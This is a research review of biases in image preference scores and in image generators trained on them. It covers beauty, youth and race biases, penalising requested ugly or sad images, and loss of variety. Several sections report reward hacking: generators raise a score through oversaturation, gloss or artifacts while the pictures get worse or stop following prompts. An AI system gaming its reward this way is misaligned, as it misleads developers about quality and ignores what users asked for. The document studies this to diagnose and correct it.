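Two other studies find similar norms when prompts do mention appearance. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated images from prompts with traits that people regard as positive, neutral or negative. Women and non-binary people who use social media rated 1,200 of the images, of which 86.5% showed people with lighter skin and 74% showed people in the younger age groups. Prompts for "ugly" traits, such as a wide nose, tended to produce more sexualised images. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural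 Harm*, argue that Western norms of beauty affect both which faces generators show and which faces classifiers recognise correctly.

Generated faces may also change how people judge real ones. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 people assessed job applicants from profiles with photographs. Those who saw eight very attractive AI-generated faces among the applicants advanced 72.5% of the other candidates to an interview, while those who saw ordinary photographs advanced 77.4% of the same candidates. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect. The AI-generated faces were far more attractive than the retouched ones, so the difference in effect may have come from attractiveness rather than AI generation.

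### What remains after typicality

Typicality explains some of these results, including the match between gender and occupation and perhaps the preference for oval faces. It does not account well for the direction in which faces change under HPSv2.1 and PickScore, because the average adult is not between 16 and 24, and a preference for average faces would penalise very slim faces as well as chubby ones.

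Youth, slimness and grooming could still affect scores partly by making faces easier to process. Young skin has fewer lines, and makeup evens out the skin while making the eyes and lips stand out, which should make a face simpler and clearer. PickScore rose with edits that added lipstick (0.51), and HPSv2.1 rose with rosy cheeks (0.41). Nobody has measured how much of this comes from smoothness or contrast and how much from what youth and makeup mean to people. The effect of femininity is harder to explain by ease of processing, and ImageReward and CLIP scores seem to move in the opposite direction.

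The faces that López and Triesch used would allow a direct test, because they already have attractiveness ratings and measures of ease and typicality. A researcher could score them with HPSv3, whose training data includes real photographs, and check whether attractiveness still predicts the score after controlling for ease, typicality and age. It probably would, because ease and typicality predict attractiveness poorly.

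Whether the remainder is beauty depends on whether the person or the picture is being judged. Raters broadly agree about which faces are attractive and take pleasure in them, so attractiveness is a form of beauty by the definition of Reber and colleagues. But it belongs to the person in the picture. An attractive sitter doesn't stop a snapshot from being dull, and a portrait of a wrinkled old man can be a beautiful picture. A model that scores the dull snapshot higher for the sitter's looks has learned something beyond typicality, but it confuses the person's beauty with the picture's. For a user who asked for "a photo of a face", that is a bias. The change of race and the added nudity are harder to defend as beauty of either kind, since the prompts asked for neither and HPS scores white faces higher whatever the prompt says about the person's character.

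Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction adds a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness, normally a negative one, to the score:

corrected score = score + *b* × attractiveness + *c*.

They chose *b* and *c* so that the corrected score reveals as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. They set them on 1,000 images from each generator and tested the correction on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and it was at most 0.11 for every combination of the four models and five generators.

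The correction takes little work, but it depends on a network that predicts attractiveness and has its own biases. It also removes credit for anything that tends to accompany attractive faces, which could include good lighting or sharp focus. Better data would avoid this problem. Asking raters about fidelity instead of preference weakened the bias, and participants who took longer over the survey seemed to show less of it, though that trend was not statistically significant. ImageReward's raters had to assess each image on several qualities before ranking it, which may have slowed them down and directed their attention to the picture instead of the person.

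## Requests for ugly, abstract or sad images

When Mannering and colleagues asked for a photo of an unattractive face and then raised the HPSv2.1 score, the faces became attractive. Any request for something unpleasant can create the same conflict between matching the prompt and looking nice. A satirist may want a squalid street, or an illustrator a frightened child, and a preference model then has to compare an image that fits the request with a nicer one that doesn't. Such requests are a good test because the prompt determines which image is right, regardless of what people find beautiful.

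### Captions rewritten to ask for bad pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built a test of this kind from 300 captions in COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They took 12 aesthetic dimensions, including lighting, colour and detail, from VisionReward, a preference model whose raters followed written guidelines for each dimension. For each caption, they picked two to four dimensions at random and gave a language model the guidelines' descriptions of a bad picture on those dimensions, and the model rewrote the caption to ask for those faults. In one example from the published data, *aas benchmark 2*, the original caption describes a toilet in a bathroom stall next to a trash can. The rewritten caption asks for the same scene without light or shadow, looking random and unfinished, with flat surfaces and no texture.

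Image generators made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each preference model then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A model was counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that a language-model judge had chosen as the better match. Guo and colleagues left out ties and checked the judge against human raters. For comparison, they also tested CLIP and BLIP, two networks that match pictures with text but were not trained on human preferences.

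The table compares the results with figures from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well such models predict which of two images people prefer. *HPSv3* used a larger CLIP and an earlier HPSv2, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Correct on the rewritten prompts | Correct on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | Not tested |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 48.6% |
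| PickScore | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| HPS | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 58.6% |
| MPS | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| HPSv2.1 (HPSv2 in the last column) | 56.5% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 76.9% |

HPSv3 predicts people's choices best, though on a test set from its own developers, and does worst on the rewritten prompts. Failure to understand the prompts probably isn't the reason. A model that couldn't interpret them and had no bias toward prettier pictures would be right about half the time, while one that ignored them and always picked the prettier picture would nearly always be wrong. HPSv3's accuracy falls between the two, so the prompt probably affects its scores, but usually less than the picture's looks do.

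The results for CLIP and BLIP also suggest that preference training is the cause. PickScore, MPS and the first two versions of HPS build on CLIP, and ImageReward builds on BLIP. All of them did worse than CLIP and BLIP did without preference training. This comparison doesn't cover HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues built on Qwen2-VL, a newer network that reads text and images together. Qwen2-VL probably understands the prompts at least as well as CLIP, but running it on the same pairs before any preference training would show whether it does.

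CLIP's high accuracy on these requests doesn't show that it can judge beauty. This accuracy measures whether scores follow the request, which is easy even for a model that can't judge beauty. In Ma and colleagues' test, CLIP predicted people's choices no better than chance, so its scores had little bias toward pretty pictures that could conflict with the requests.

Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models penalise ugly, abstract or sad images even when the user has asked for them. This fairly describes HPSv3 but not PickScore, which was about as accurate as the general-purpose model GPT-5-Chat (85.3%). PickScore also predicted people's choices about as well as HPSv2 did, so a model can learn what people like and still take the prompt into account. The difference may come from how the training data were collected. The people who supplied PickScore's data wrote their own prompts and knew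 what they wanted, whereas HPSv3's raters judged pictures for other people's prompts and were told to consider more than the match between text and image.

### Happy and unhappy pictures

Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to make happy pictures and then edit each one into an angry, a fearful and a sad version. The edits were meant to change only the emotion. Each model scored the happy picture and an edited version against a prompt that described the negative emotion. The table shows how often the edited version scored higher.

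| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When a prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy picture higher than the angry one about four times out of five. Guo and colleagues' conference poster shows one face that scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid. The other preference models did better. HPSv2 usually scored the requested emotion higher, and ImageReward was near chance for anger and fear but not for sadness.

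A weakness of the design is that every unhappy picture was an edit of a happy original. Xu's experiments with skin and background showed that some models give edited photographs lower scores whatever the edit. Xu didn't test HPSv3, so nobody knows how much of its preference for happy pictures comes from traces of editing. Editing angry faces to look happy would show this. Traces of editing wouldn't easily explain why angry faces scored so much lower than sad ones, although anger may require larger changes to a face.

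### Deliberate blur and real paintings

The rewritten captions are artificial, so Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 photographs from AVA with deliberate effects such as painterly blur and ghostly figures. On average, HPSv3 scored a clean image that did not fit the description 5.90 points higher than the photograph that did. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap that large means that more than 99% of people would be predicted to choose the clean image. HPSv3's own formula treats each score as a bell curve instead of a single number, which makes its predictions less extreme, but the gap is still very large given that the photograph fits the description.

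About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a collection of artworks with aesthetic ratings, had a mean HPSv3 score of 5.86. Nano Banana's pictures for the plain captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the average painting scored about two standard deviations lower. In Ma and colleagues' own comparison of generators, SDXL's pictures for art prompts averaged 7.63. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73. Both had plain factual captions, so scoring them didn't require understanding any deeper meaning.

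Unpleasantness can hardly explain the score for Matisse's painting, which shows bathers by the sea in dabs of bright colour. HPSv3 was trained mainly on photographs and generated images, so real brushstrokes may be rare in its training data, in which case the low score would not reflect a judgement of taste. Guo and colleagues reply that a generator trained on the score will learn to avoid these styles whatever the cause. They are right about the harm, but the average of 5.86 is weak evidence about what HPSv3 rewards. The average may also hide large differences between styles, like those between the LAION predictor's scores for abstract paintings and landscapes. LAPIS includes human ratings, so a better test would be whether HPSv3 ranks the paintings in the same order as people do.

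### How HPSv3's developers chose raters and pairs

Ma and colleagues were unusually strict in choosing their raters and training examples. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and candidate annotators had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, which was used for training only if a confidence measure based on their answers exceeded 95%. The earlier model had no such entry test for expertise, and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes its raters as average annotators, not experts.

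Ma and colleagues also filtered the photographs, keeping some 58,000 of about five million and favouring those with the highest aesthetic scores in each category. They trained their own aesthetic predictor for this because they found that Schuhmann's predictor strongly preferred oil paintings. That preference is further evidence against calling Schuhmann's predictor a measure of photorealism.

Guo and colleagues object that the confidence filter discards disagreement, where unusual tastes would show up. They also point out that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. To see how strong the effect of such a filter can be, suppose that 70% of raters prefer clean pictures to blurred ones and 30% prefer the blurred ones. Nine people judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which at least eight agree.

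| | Every single vote | Pairs on which eight or nine of nine agree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs kept | 100% | 19.6% |
| Clean picture wins | 70% | 99.8% |
| Score gap that training learns | 0.85 | 6.1 |

The filter nearly erases a taste that almost a third of people share. It also multiplies the score gap by seven, so the prompt can no longer outweigh a preference that it could easily have outweighed before. This example overstates the effect because it assumes the same 30% chance for every pair. Some blurred pictures are much better than others, and a few would win easily.

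HPSv3's training data are also broader than the objection implies. The confidence filter applied to 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. Another 470,000 came from random subsets of the data behind PickScore and ImageReward, and 150,000 were choices by users of Midjourney, an image generator. Not all disagreement reflects taste, either. In two examples that Ma and colleagues published, the fastest annotators took about a second, and filtering out careless clicks improves the data. Ma and colleagues also trained versions of their network on Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 or ImageReward data alone. If the Pick-a-Pic version did well on Guo and colleagues' prompts, the problem would lie in the newer data rather than the network.

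### The case against averaged taste

The team at Krea, which makes image generators, has a broader complaint that would apply even if developers kept every vote. In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), the team argues that pooling many people's judgements helps when there is a right answer, as with anatomy or legible text, but is almost harmful for taste. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of choices will please neither.

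As with AVA's averages, a glossy stock picture that two users both find acceptable can have a higher average score than either user's favourite. A generator that maximised the average would make only stock pictures. Pictures with high averages are those that few people dislike, and they are likely to be typical.

The Krea team also reports that the LAION predictor favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of the team's argument, lists smooth skin and bland compositions as part of the "AI look". Some of these features should make a picture easier to process, since a blurred background separates the subject from its surroundings and smooth skin leaves less detail to take in. But the team's account rests on developers' observations, and neither source measures how often these features occur.

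### What generators do with the same requests

Guo and colleagues also checked whether generators follow the rewritten prompts. A generator succeeded if the judge found that its picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt even slightly better than its picture from the plain caption did. The table also gives the average HPSv3 score of the supposedly bad pictures, scored against the plain caption, so a high number means they still looked conventionally good.

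| Generator | Success rate | HPSv3 score of the "bad" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 2.7 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 9.1 |
| PrefFlux (Flux Dev with preference training) | 59.7% | 10.2 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev with preference training) | 36.3% | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 6.5 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 68.7% | 10.7 |

In almost two-thirds of cases, DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained to maximise a preference score, did no better with the rewritten prompt than with the plain caption. When Guo and colleagues started it from a picture that Nano Banana had successfully spoiled, and gave it the prompt that asked for the faults, it cleaned the picture up. It also did poorly on negative emotions. Its angry faces scored 0.27 on BLIP for matching the requested emotion, against 0.51 for Flux Dev's, but its happy faces scored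 0.61 against 0.50.

Flux Krea did far better than DanceFlux, although it too went through preference training. The release note, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls it an "opinionated" model with a distinctive look, which fits the Krea team's argument that training should follow a particular taste. But Guo and colleagues note that Flux Krea began from a rawer version of Flux, so its success may be due more to its starting point than to the kind of training. Flux Dev is a better comparison for DanceFlux, and the drop from Flux Dev's 56.0% to DanceFlux's 36.3% is still large.

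Preference training does not always have this effect. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev. Training Stable Diffusion on PickScore greatly raised the HPSv3 scores of its bad pictures but lowered its success rate by only two points, too little to distinguish from chance. This fits PickScore's good results as a scorer.

On the poster, Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher than Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs for prompts about subjects such as war and pollution. They think DanceFlux removed the criticism and produced polished pictures instead. They reasonably chose not to measure how critical a picture is, so the higher scores may simply reflect the polish rather than the missing criticism.

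### Plain faults, sensible defaults and the judge

HPSv3 penalises blur, noise and warped shapes even when the prompt specifies them. One could defend this because these effects are usually faults, hardly anyone requests them, and a developer who wants to catch a generator's mistakes needs a score that penalises them. The rewritten captions also came from guidelines for recognising bad pictures, not from artists, and some of the pictures they describe, such as a toilet without shadows, have little artistic value. However, the preference models receive the request in the prompt, and the photographers in AVA chose the effects themselves, which weakens the defence. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, warn that filters for training data may likewise discard a blurred picture as poor when the blur was an artistic choice. They use such filters only to remove extremely bad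 images.

Another defence is that a score should favour attractive pictures because most people want them. This is reasonable when the prompt leaves the matter open, and Guo and colleagues accept that a system may have such a default. They object to it overriding users who have explicitly asked for something else. A developer can offer both the default and the exceptions, since Nano Banana made conventionally good pictures from the plain captions and followed the rewritten ones 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues use separate reward models for the two goals during training. One scores general looks, while the other splits the prompt into requirements and checks the picture against each. Someone still has to decide how much each score counts when they conflict.

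Relying on a language-model judge is a more technical problem. If the judge interpreted prompts too literally, it could favor an exaggerated fault over a subtle one, and BLIP might score well because it has the same bias. Guo and colleagues also used BLIP as a second judge of the generators. BLIP ranked DanceFlux last too, but with a success rate of 81% instead of 36%, so DanceFlux's last place seems more reliable than the size of the gap. The emotion test for scorers avoids the problem if Nano Banana made the edits properly, because the edit determines the right answer.

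### Ease, pleasantness or typicality

Most of the faults in the rewritten prompts, such as blur and noise, make a picture harder to process, so a model that rewarded ease of processing would give it a low score. A model that rewarded craft or typicality would do the same, so the overall accuracies don't show which explanation is right.

Some prompts ask for clutter, noise or distortion, while others, like the one for the toilet, ask for flat surfaces without shadow or texture, which makes a picture simpler. The published data list each pair's dimensions and HPSv3 scores, so a researcher could compare HPSv3's scores for the two kinds of prompt. If HPSv3 penalised flat, empty pictures as much as noisy ones, it would not be rewarding simplicity.

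Images of emotion separate ease of processing from pleasantness better. A sad face can be as sharp, symmetrical and detailed as a happy one, and people recognise it at a glance, but HPSv3 tended to score it lower even when the prompt asked for sadness. Difficulty of recognition doesn't explain the pattern across emotions either. BLIP identified anger most reliably and fear least reliably, but HPSv3 did worst on anger. If the cause were difficulty, at least for a network like BLIP, HPSv3 should have done worst on fear.

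A more likely explanation is that HPSv3 rewards pleasant content. If so, it may have learned this from its raters, since people's judgements of beauty show a similar pattern. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) analysed ratings of 347 photographs by 511 people. Photographs that aroused more joy and satisfaction got higher beauty ratings, and those that aroused more disgust, anxiety, disappointment or confusion got lower ones. Fluency theory would predict the lower ratings for confusing photographs, but a picture can be disgusting or disappointing without being hard to process.

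A reward model that favors pleasant content would track something beyond processing fluency, but its scores would be no closer to measuring artistic merit. Reber and colleagues allow for this difference by distinguishing beauty from aesthetic value, since a picture like *The Scream* can have great value without giving much pleasure. A model that scores pictures only by the pleasure they give will undervalue such work, even if it predicts most people's choices well.

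Typicality could still explain part of the result. People smile for cameras, so HPSv3's training data probably contained more happy faces than angry ones. Testing scenes where people usually look unhappy would help to separate the effects of typicality and pleasantness. If the prompt described a funeral and HPSv3 scored a smiling mourner above a grieving one, it would be rewarding pleasantness over what is typical of the scene.

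## Image generators trained to maximise a preference score

A preference model that scores a pretty picture above one that is more faithful to the prompt does limited harm if developers only use it to rank finished pictures. But if they train a generator to maximise its scores, the generator shifts towards whatever pictures score highest, even if they are unlike any that people have rated. Training therefore tests what the score rewards more severely than ranking does.

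### How a generator learns from a score

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, describe a common way to train them on a score. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and the reward model scores them. Each picture then gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

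advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training raises the probability of denoising steps that led to pictures with positive advantages and lowers the probability of steps that led to pictures with negative advantages. A cap limits how much each update can change the generator.

Suppose that four pictures score 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.35. Their mean is 0.31 and their standard deviation is about 0.0255. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. The advantages would be the same if the gaps between the scores were ten times smaller. So when four pictures are about equally good, a slight bias toward red in the score can affect the generator's training as much as a large difference in quality would.

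Another method uses the score's gradient. Because a reward model is a neural network, a developer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, and trace the effect back through the generator to its weights. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports visible changes in the generator FLUX within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for the group method. But tracing the gradient through every denoising step is unstable and takes a lot of computation, so earlier methods trained only the last few steps. Those steps mostly determine texture and colour, so these are the easiest features to exploit for a higher score.

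Shen and colleagues trained three versions of FLUX on PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on the last quarter and one on all of it. For 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three pictures was the most oversaturated, oversmoothed or lacking in detail. They most often marked the picture from the version trained on the last quarter. Some of the gloss that people associate with preference scores may therefore come from the training method.

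Either method can include a KL penalty of strength β. When β is small, the exact solution to the penalised objective turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If two pictures start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.01, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.01, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.001.

### Strong colours and simple scenes

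Hong and colleagues trained separate copies of Janus-Pro, a generator from DeepSeek, on different scores. One copy learned from HPS, another from an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture, and another from a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

The copy trained on HPS made pictures with vivid backgrounds and colours so strong they looked unreal. The copies trained on the detector and on the prompt-matching model made simpler scenes centred on the objects. This makes sense, since a detector finds a lone handbag more easily than one in a crowded shop. So the drift towards simplicity came from the scores that check a picture's content, not from the beauty score.

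The copies that made simpler scenes also got lower beauty scores from HPS and the LAION predictor as they trained. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, 400 steps of training on CLIP, which also measures the match with the prompt, raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered HPS by 2.8%. The lower HPS scores don't prove that HPS penalises simplicity, because Janus-Pro's pictures had also become less realistic, and Hong and colleagues judged the scenes' simplicity by eye. Compressing the pictures from before and after training would be an easy way to measure it.

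The strong colours may come from a gap in the training data, like the one that Parraga and colleagues tried to fill with deliberately ugly photographs. A preference model trained on few garish pictures could learn to give higher scores for more colour without learning to lower them when there is too much. The pictures still looked oversaturated when the detector's score was added to HPS.

### Distorted objects

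Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets in images after training on HPS, but these distortions also appeared after training on every other score they tried. They are therefore weak evidence about beauty scores in particular, since training a generator on any score that doesn't measure the structure of objects can produce them.

To test whether the scores reflect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. The LAION predictor scored the clean picture higher in 42% of pairs. Guessing would give a result that far from 50% only about once in fifty tries, so the predictor probably tended slightly to score the faulty pictures higher. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is no better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in 68%, counting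 a tie as half.

The pictures in a pair differed in more than their artifacts, so the faulty ones may have been more colourful or elaborate. Even so, the result fits badly with the idea that these scores track ease of recognition. A five-legged cow is less typical and harder to make sense of than an ordinary cow, so a score that measured either quality well should penalise the extra leg. If HPS and the LAION predictor reward typicality, it must be typicality of a picture's overall look, not of the things in it.

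### A higher score from worse pictures

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) raised the LAION predictor's score by adjusting FLUX's starting noise, as ReNO does. Without restraint on the noise, the LAION score kept rising over 500 steps while the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts.

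Unlike the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and ImageReward take the prompt as input, so part of this fall comes from pictures no longer showing what the prompt described. The cartoon-like artifacts suggest that the pictures also looked worse.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained Stable Diffusion itself with a limited number of calls to the LAION predictor. An earlier method, SEIKO, reached an average LAION score of 7.80, well above the 7.09 median for Cortès's Paris street scenes. But its pictures averaged −1.69 on ImageReward, and the average measured visual difference between them was only 0.24. Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, reached 7.87 on the LAION predictor and 1.14 on ImageReward, with an average visual difference of 0.53.

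Both methods used a KL penalty. SQDF also gives less weight to the early denoising steps, where predictions of the finished picture are unreliable, and reuses good pictures from earlier in training. The comparison shows that pictures can have very high LAION scores and still be varied and faithful to the prompt. The predictor gives almost the same score to good and bad pictures, so the training method determines which kind the generator makes.

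### Loss of variety

A generator that maximises a score may also keep making the same kind of picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this preference mode collapse. They compared versions of FLUX trained by several methods to maximise the HPSv2.1 score, on a benchmark of 3,200 prompts split equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones.

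Face prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows, and a face-recognition network measures how alike the resulting faces are. Style prompts name one of 27 styles. To measure stylistic range, Chen and colleagues match each picture to the painting closest to it in style from a large collection, estimate how much of the collection such matches would eventually cover, and divide by the same estimate for real paintings. For layout, they measure how little the objects' positions overlap between pictures made from the same prompt. For tone, they add up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

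| Version of FLUX | HPSv2.1 score | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

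DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which use the group method, raised the HPSv2.1 score most and reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO kept a quarter of the original range of styles. SRPO and D²-Align, which change the score before training on it, mostly preserved or increased variety.

The measures for faces, styles and tones use prompts that ask for different things, so they partly record whether the generator follows instructions. If a request for Rococo and a request for Cubism produce the same look, the generator has failed to follow at least one of them. Only the layout measure compares pictures made from the same prompt.

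Pictures from these generators converged on a glossy, overly smooth and often overexposed look. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced this look even when prompts asked for dim lighting or black and white. When 20 people chose the generator that best delivered the requested variety of tone, FLUX without preference training got 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

Other automatic measures also got worse. Under Flow-GRPO, the score from a newer aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and accuracy on a test of whether the requested objects appear correctly fell from 0.66 to 0.52. So a rise in the HPSv2.1 score doesn't mean that another learned measure of beauty will also rise.

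### Other causes of sameness

The similarity of the pictures would be evidence against HPSv2.1 in particular only if generators trained on other scores still produced varied pictures. Liu and colleagues point out that maximising any score tends to narrow a generator's output, because as β approaches zero the generator increasingly produces only the top-scoring picture. This would happen even if the score measured beauty perfectly.

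In practice, variety can disappear long before β gets that small. The KL penalty affects training only through pictures that the generator still makes, so it can't bring back a kind of picture that has stopped appearing. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise to the prompts' vectors, training on groups of pictures without outliers, and rewarding differences within a group. At the same level of reward, their pictures were 4% to 81% more varied than those from competing methods, so ordinary training removes more variety than the score requires.

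Some generators also produce little variety before further training on a score. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, made four pictures per prompt with SDXL-Turbo and with FLUX.1 schnell. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 if the four pictures are identical and 4 if they are completely different. Both generators averaged about 2.0.

Both are distilled models, trained to make a picture in very few steps by imitating a slower generator. Distillation may itself reduce variety. The generators are an imperfect control because their developers may have filtered the training data for attractiveness or used human preferences at an earlier stage.

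Harrington and colleagues then adjusted the starting noise to make the four pictures differ while keeping their HPSv2 scores high. For SDXL-Turbo, the Vendi score rose to 4.0 and the average HPSv2 score rose slightly, from 0.284 to 0.292. A separate measure of visual difference, which they were not optimising, also rose, from 0.26 to 0.46. For FLUX.1 schnell, the Vendi score rose to only 2.75 and HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293. So SDXL-Turbo, at least, could still make varied pictures without lowering their average HPSv2 score.

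The evidence against HPSv2.1 is stronger where it gives higher scores to the look that training converges on. Chen and colleagues describe a prompt for a minimalist picture that produced an oily, over-rendered one, which HPSv2.1 scored high and a person scored low. A bias of this kind explains why training makes images glossy in particular, while the theory of Liu and colleagues explains only why the images converge on a single look.

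### Relative scores and corrected scores

SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues developed, tries to remove such biases by scoring each picture twice. They add a phrase for a look they want, such as realism, to the prompt for one score, and a phrase for a look they don't want to the prompt for the other. They then train on the difference. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by multiplying its vector with the prompt's vector, so the difference is

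reward = picture vector · (wanted text vector − unwanted text vector).

Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything in the picture that raises both equally. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 tends to favour reddish tones, PickScore purple pictures and ImageReward overexposed areas. If these features raise a score regardless of the prompt, subtraction will remove the reward for adding them. The favoured features differ between models, so a shared human preference for pictures that are easy to process is unlikely to explain them.

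Trained annotators and experts rated pictures for 500 prompts. Training FLUX with SRPO increased the share they rated excellent overall from 5.3% to 29.4%, but the average HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289. Training with DanceGRPO raised the score to 0.297, but the share rated excellent fell to 3.7%. So the score did not reflect a large improvement, and it rose despite what was, if anything, a decline. However, the ratings covered realism and detail, which Shen and colleagues had trained SRPO to improve, so they may overstate its general appeal.

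Chen and colleagues developed D²-Align after noticing that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. They learn a correction to the prompt's vector instead of choosing a word by hand. They first hold the generator fixed and adjust the correction until the generator's pictures score as highly as possible. Then they fix the correction and train the generator on the corrected score.

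The correction is learned from FLUX's pictures before this training, so it probably makes the score favour the look FLUX already had, which would make it work partly like a KL penalty. D²-Align also finished with a lower HPSv2.1 score than DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, so it may have kept more variety simply because it optimised the score less. But adding the correction to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, also reduced the collapse, which suggests that a bias in the score causes some of the sameness.

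People preferred D²-Align's pictures in 48.2% of choices among five generators, including SRPO. D²-Align and SRPO each came out best in their own team's study, so it is unclear which works better. Both studies show that people can prefer a generator with a lower HPSv2.1 score.

### Targets for each prompt and penalties for artifacts

Another explanation for reward hacking is that the best attainable score varies by prompt, so training every prompt towards the same high target encourages hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues this, and shows the variation with 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts. But the paper's formula subtracts the score from a constant target, and a constant has no effect on the gradient, so the shared target can't be the problem by itself. The more likely problem is that training has no stopping point and keeps raising the score after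 a prompt's pictures are as good as they can get.

The proposed remedy does provide a stopping point. Before training, the generator makes many pictures for each prompt and several reward models score them. Training then aims for the best combinations of scores among those pictures, which are known to be attainable. In human evaluations, this method won nearly 80% of comparisons. The paper also argues that weak reward models are easier to exploit. HPS predicted 73% of people's choices on two datasets, while two newer models predicted 88%.

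Hong and colleagues instead penalise faults directly. Their ArtifactReward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the 202 pairs, though they had developed it on pictures of the same kind.

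The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the larger version of Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without this penalty.

| Training score | Realism | Beauty | Realism with penalty | Beauty with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Prompt matching | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

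GPT-4o rated the generator's pictures as more beautiful but less realistic after training on HPS. Adding the penalty raised the realism rating well above the untrained generator's and lowered the beauty rating to slightly above it. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower beauty ratings to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, much of what HPS training had added was saturation, which raises GPT-4o's beauty ratings as well as HPS scores.

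### Five million votes

A better preference model might make such repairs unnecessary. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one on about five million votes comparing pictures from more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard. During training, they randomly altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the model would depend less on such properties.

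Ban and colleagues then trained FLUX.2, a newer generator in the FLUX family, on this score alone. The score kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then declined. The pictures drifted towards what the researchers call "generic embellishment" and sometimes left out things requested in the prompt.

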